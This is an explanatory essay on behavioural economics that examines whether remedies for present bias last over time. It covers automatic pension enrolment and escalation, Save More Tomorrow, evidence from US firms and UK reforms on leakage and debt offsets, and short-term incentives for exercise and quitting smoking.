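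Slow feedback makes it harder for people to foresee their own choices, though it doesn't prevent every kind of learning. A payday borrower finds out within two weeks whether they have borrowed again and what it cost. A saver can quickly find out whether they made this month's deposit, but they don't see what missing it costs until retirement, so nothing prompts them to notice the pattern. To learn sooner, they would have to write down each January how much they expect to save and check it in December. After five years, the record would probably predict the sixth year better than their intentions do. It might not predict how they would respond to a new kind of pension plan, since even experienced borrowers were wrong about the $100 offer.

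## Do remedies last over decades?

People who wrongly expect to keep their plans have no reason to agree to a penalty for breaking them. In the Minnesota trial, a projection of retirement income led only about one more employee in eighty to change anything. In a 2001 survey at a large American employer, 68% of staff thought they were saving too little and 24% planned to save more soon, but only 3% did (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*). Many economists concluded that it is easier to change what happens when people do nothing.

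### Making saving the default

Many American workers save for retirement in a 401(k), an account that their employer sets up and often pays into. Under the older arrangement, new employees had to sign up to start saving. With automatic enrolment, the employer puts a set share of pay into the account, usually 3–6%, unless the employee opts out. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that this change raised participation at one large company from 37% to 86%. Employer matching had a much smaller effect. When another company with automatic enrolment stopped matching its workers' contributions, participation fell by only 8 percentage points.

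The default has such a large effect partly because people procrastinate. A different employer made all new staff choose a contribution rate by a deadline, and after three months participation was 28 percentage points higher than when staff had to sign up themselves. Without the deadline, participation took two and a half years to reach the same level. Most of these people apparently wanted to join but kept putting it off.

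Unlike a commitment device, a default also helps people who don't know that they procrastinate. But it can keep people at a low contribution rate as easily as a high one. One company began with a default of 3% of pay and later raised it to 6%, the lowest rate that earned the full employer match. After 15 to 24 months, 24% of those who had started at 3% were contributing 6%, compared with 49% of those who had started at 6%.

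### Save More Tomorrow

Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Save More Tomorrow*, proposed a plan meant to get the benefits of inertia without leaving people at a 3% savings rate. Workers agree now to save more from future pay rises. Their savings rate then goes up with the first pay packet after each rise until it reaches a maximum, and they can leave the plan whenever they like.

Each feature addresses a known difficulty. The sacrifice is months away, so present bias gives people little reason to refuse it. Tying it to a pay rise helps because people dislike a cut in take-home pay much more than they like an equal gain, and they tend to judge both in dollars without adjusting for inflation. Once people have joined, inertia keeps them in.

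A midsize manufacturing company tried the plan in 1998. An investment consultant met 286 employees and advised most of them to raise their saving by up to 5% of pay at once. 79 agreed. He suggested that the other 207 instead raise their saving by 3 percentage points with each annual pay rise, and 162 of them (78%) accepted. Hourly workers' rises averaged 3.25%, so a worker earning $1,000 a week and saving 3.5% would have taken home about $965 both before and after the first increase, ignoring tax.

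Four-fifths of the employees who joined the plan were still in it after the third pay rise, and those who left kept the higher saving rate they had reached. The average saving rate of those who joined rose from 3.5% to 11.6% in 28 months, and the published version of *Save More Tomorrow* (2004) reports 13.6% after 40 months. Employees who had immediately followed the consultant's advice went from 4.4% to 9.1%, then slipped to 8.7%.

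These results come from people who chose to join after a personal meeting, not from a randomised trial, so the participants might have saved more anyway. The figures also cover only employees who stayed with the company throughout. A forty-year career usually includes many job changes, which turned out to matter a great deal.

### The nine firms

Employers and governments adopted automatic enrolment and automatic escalation before there was evidence on whole careers. Under automatic escalation, the employer raises each worker's contribution every year unless the worker opts out. By 2022 American law required most new 401(k) plans to use both policies. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) reassessed them in *Smaller than We Thought?*. Several of these researchers had produced the early findings in favour of automatic enrolment.

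The study covered nine firms that had introduced one or both policies for new staff, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. It calculated how much retirement money each employee had left after the job ended, assuming a 5% return, and converted that into the steady share of pay that would have produced the same sum.

Suppose a worker earning $40,000 contributes 3% for two years and the employer matches it. The worker appears to be saving 6% of pay, or $4,800 in total. If the worker leaves too early to keep the employer's half, and then spends half of what remains, $1,200 is left, which is equivalent to saving 1.5% of pay. To describe a whole career, the researchers assumed people would behave the same way in every later job.

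Researchers first estimated the effect by taking contributions in the first year and assuming that they continued and that 85% of workers accepted each automatic increase. By that method, the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6% of pay across the nine firms, compared with 0.6% in the full calculation. The table shows how the estimate shrinks as the calculation includes more of what happened.

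| What the estimate takes into account | Automatic enrolment only (4 firms) | Escalation added to existing enrolment (2 firms) | Both introduced together (3 firms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year only, assuming 85% accept increases | – | 1.82% | 3.50% |
| First year, with actual acceptance of the first increase | 2.20% | 0.82% | 3.12% |
| Five years of contributions | 1.84% | 0.66% | 2.41% |
| Employer money lost by leaving early | 1.48% | 0.60% | 1.84% |
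| Money withdrawn, mostly on leaving | 0.62% | 0.23% | 0.81% |

At a 5% annual return, a worker earning a steady $50,000 a year would gain about $157,000 over 40 years by saving an extra 2.6% of pay, and about $36,000 by saving an extra 0.6%.

### Where the gain goes

Part of the early gain from automatic enrolment was temporary, because workers hired under the old rules joined later but then raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month. Most of the increases from automatic escalation would have happened without it.

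Workers also opted out of escalation much more often than expected. In a wider group of 21 firms, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some of the rest had already reached the maximum rate, but even among employees below the maximum, acceptance fell from 54% to 48% to 39%. The earlier figure of 85% came mostly from firms where the data ended before the first increase was due, so it missed anyone who opted out at the last minute.

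People also change jobs, and in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, 29% of new employees had left their employer within a year and 52% within three. At four of the nine firms, workers who left within three years forfeited everything the employer had paid in. Workers who moved to another firm with automatic escalation started again at the bottom, so someone whose contributions had risen from 3% to 6% of pay would probably go back to 3%.

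At most of the firms, the largest loss came when departing workers withdrew 42% of their balances as cash. During the study period, an employer could close an account holding less than $1,000 and send the worker a cheque, and workers took more than 90% of the money in these accounts as cash. Workers with at least $20,000 withdrew 11–16%. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the share of balances lost was about 9 percentage points higher among the workers it covered than among other workers.

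These estimates come from nine firms, and the effect varied from almost nothing at one to 1.4% of pay at another. The workers hired before and after the change also differed somewhat in age and salary, though adjusting for this did not change the overall findings. The calculation treats money that workers moved into another retirement account as saved for good and assumes that they repaid every 401(k) loan, which probably makes the final estimate too high.

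Acceptance of escalation may have been unusually low at these firms. In Vanguard's plans, 63% of workers accepted the first increase and 60% the third. When Choi and colleagues adjusted their estimates to match these acceptance rates, the estimated effect rose from 0.23% to 0.87% of pay for escalation alone, and from 0.81% to 1.11% for both policies together. This adjustment favors the policies because it assumes that none of the added increases would have happened anyway.

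A gain of 0.6% of pay is still worthwhile for a low-cost policy, and it goes mostly to people who would otherwise save nothing. At the firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the share of workers with no retirement savings from the job fell by 25 percentage points before counting withdrawals and lost employer contributions, and by 12 points after.

### A lifetime that nobody has observed yet

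Automatic enrolment became common in the United States only after 2006, and someone who joined at 25 that year will not reach 65 until 2046. Economists therefore have to use models to estimate effects beyond the years observed so far. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Taha Choukhmane, 2025) used data from more than 100 American plans and a representative British panel. It found that automatic enrolment raised saving after 12 months, but that much of the gain had disappeared after 36. The average increase by then was modest, though saving had become less unequal.

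In Choukhmane's 2019 draft, British workers whose previous employer had enrolled them automatically were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the next employer's pension if they had to sign up for it, and their contributions were lower by 0.35% of pay. One would expect the opposite if automatic enrolment taught people a habit of saving. According to Choi and colleagues, Choukhmane found no such drop when the next employer also enrolled its staff automatically.

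The draft's model predicted that the default would have almost no long-run effect on wealth except among people with the lowest lifetime earnings. In the model, many people stay with the default because changing their contribution costs about $250 in time, money and attention. Earlier estimates of this cost ran to thousands of dollars because they treated a year without contributions as a permanent loss of tax relief and employer money. If people can make up much of the loss by contributing more later, a small cost is enough to explain why they delay. The default has a lasting effect on low earners because a flat $250 matters more to them.

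On this account, the default's large effect is only weak evidence that people are making a large mistake. The draft concluded that a government as patient as its workers should let them sign up for themselves, while a more patient government, or one more concerned about low earners, should enrol them automatically at a rate close to the one that earns the full employer match. So the case for automatic enrolment depends partly on whether the government should defer to workers' own impatience.

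### Whether the money in the pension is new

Even if a pension grows, the saver may have less money elsewhere. The United Kingdom is the best place to test this because its law has required employers to enrol their staff in a pension since 2012. That year, just over 40% of eligible private-sector employees were saving in a workplace pension. By 2024, 89% were, according to the IFS's *Automatic enrolment*, though a government-appointed commission still judges that 15 million people are saving too little.

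UK employers with fewer than 30 staff had to start enrolling workers in pensions automatically on randomly assigned dates. In *Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?*, Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues (2024) used this to measure the effects of enrolment over up to 41 months. Each month of enrolment added £33–£39 to the average worker's pension and £7 to unsecured debt such as personal loans and overdrafts, so borrowing offset about a fifth of the gain. Enrolled workers were also slightly more likely to have a mortgage and less likely to default on a loan. An earlier study of civilian employees of the US Army found no clear rise in most kinds of debt, but it was too small to rule out an effect of this size.

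Choukhmane and Palmer (2025), in *The Effect of Increasing Retirement Saving on Consumption, Balance Sheets, and Welfare*, used spending records from a large British bank to study what happened when the minimum total pension contribution rose from 2% of pay to 5% in April 2018 and to 8% a year later. They compared affected workers with those who already contributed more than the new minimum. For every £1 that take-home pay fell, people cut their spending by 34p, mostly on things like restaurants and leisure. The rest came from lower bank balances and more debt. People with little in the bank cut their spending most, while those with plenty mainly moved money from one account to another.

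These workers still gained wealth, because employers and tax relief added to each contribution. Each £1 cut in take-home pay put about £1.50 into the pension. Subtracting the 66p taken from savings or added to debt leaves roughly 84p more wealth, before interest on the debt and assuming employers did not recover their contributions through lower wages. But people can't draw down their savings for ever, so they may eventually cut their spending by more than the 19-month result shows.

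Choukhmane and Palmer also found that some workers paid into a pension for years while carrying credit card debt, which ordinary preferences could not explain. A time-consistent person might do this briefly to collect the employer's contribution, but over six years the card interest costs more than the contribution is worth. To fit the pattern, the model had to treat 55% of people as naive and present-biased, with an average β of about 0.55. Choukhmane's earlier model had fitted the saving data without any present bias, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether researchers can see the rest of a person's finances.

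### Savings that follow the worker

Choi and colleagues see job changes as a key weakness of the American system. They suggest letting a high contribution rate reached in one job carry over to the next. They also suggest tying automatic increases to something like age, so that a new job doesn't send people back to the start. At a conference reported in PLANSPONSOR's *Are Auto Features Falling Short of Expectations?*, Laibson proposed a shared database where a new employer could see what a worker had been contributing. He also favoured starting rates of 6–10% of pay, but thought 10% wrong for the lowest earners. He preferred to base the rate on income rather than age, because young workers sometimes have more money to spare than people about to start a family.

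They also propose making old savings harder to reach. Laibson and others have argued that present bias both makes automatic enrolment work and undoes it, because workers who never get round to opting out also find it hard to leave $3,000 alone after leaving a job. Many people under 59½ cash out even though they pay income tax and usually a 10% penalty. In a theoretical model by some of the same economists, if people differ enough in how present-biased they are, the best system locks away a large part of their wealth until retirement. Many other countries already do this with workplace pensions.

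Limits on early withdrawals can hurt people who need the money. Munnell points out in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?* that a few thousand dollars may be very welcome between jobs, so auto-enrollment helps workers more than the long-run saving figures suggest. Cashing out to pay the rent is not necessarily a mistake, since the alternative may be credit card debt or a payday loan. Beshears, Choi and their co-authors therefore suggest pairing the limits with automatic contributions to a separate emergency account. Nobody yet knows whether people would keep that account for emergencies.

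Minimum contributions also reduce the number of later choices. British workers can leave the pension, but they can't stay in and contribute less than the minimum. The share opting out did not rise significantly as the minimum rose from 2% to 8%, although many American workers turned down increases of one percentage point. Leaving had also become more expensive, because workers would lose an employer contribution that had grown from 1% to 3% of pay. In Choukhmane and Palmer's model, automatic enrolment alone did people little good over a lifetime. Doubling employers' contributions did little good either, because patient people with savings collected most of the money. The British combination of enrolment and a rising minimum benefited people as much as a 0.5% increase in retirement spending would, and present-biased people as much as a 1.4% increase. Adding £650 a year to the government's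 guaranteed income for retired people was equivalent to a 1.7% increase, partly because nobody can spend that income early.

### Exercise and smoking after the payments stop

Remedies for health habits are harder to make last than those for pension saving. A pension default keeps working while a person does nothing, but exercise takes repeated effort, so most programmes pay or remind people for a few weeks in the hope that they will form a habit. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported a trial of 54 four-week programmes with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. During the four weeks, 45% of the programmes reliably raised weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%, but only 8% had a measurable effect afterwards.

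Some people do keep exercising once a programme is over. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy found in 2009 that paying people for a month of gym visits raised attendance after the payments ended, but only among those who had not been regulars before. In a 2015 study by Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor, four weeks of payments to employees of a large company had only small lasting effects. But the researchers let some employees stake their own money on continuing once the payments stopped, and could still detect a difference in that group several years later. This is more encouraging than Carrera and colleagues' results on gym contracts, and suggests that what people are offered after a programme can matter as much as the programme itself.

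Paying people to quit smoking has had a larger lasting effect. In 2009, Kevin Volpp and colleagues reported on 878 employees of a large company, some of whom could earn up to $750 for completing a course and staying off cigarettes. Nine or twelve months after joining, 14.7% of the group offered payments had quit, compared with 5.0% of the others. Six months later, after the payments had ended, the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%. About 60% of the difference remained, but many of the people who had quit were smoking again.

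In pensions as in health, a remedy lasts only if people pass up every later chance to undo it. Suppose that each year 95% of the people still following a plan stick with it. After five years, 77% of the original group remain, which would look like a success in most trials. After 40 years, only 13% do. Real groups probably do better than this, because the people most likely to give up do so early and leave a steadier group. The damage also depends on what giving up involves. People who left Save More Tomorrow kept their higher saving rate, whereas a worker who cashes out a 401(k) loses those retirement savings and all their later growth.

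Thaler and Benartzi noted in 2001 that the typical American household built up its retirement wealth mainly through Social Security, pensions and the value of its home. People build up all three without deciding each month whether to save. But these forms of saving also leave a household with little cash when someone loses a job, and a worker who is setting aside too much can't easily adjust.
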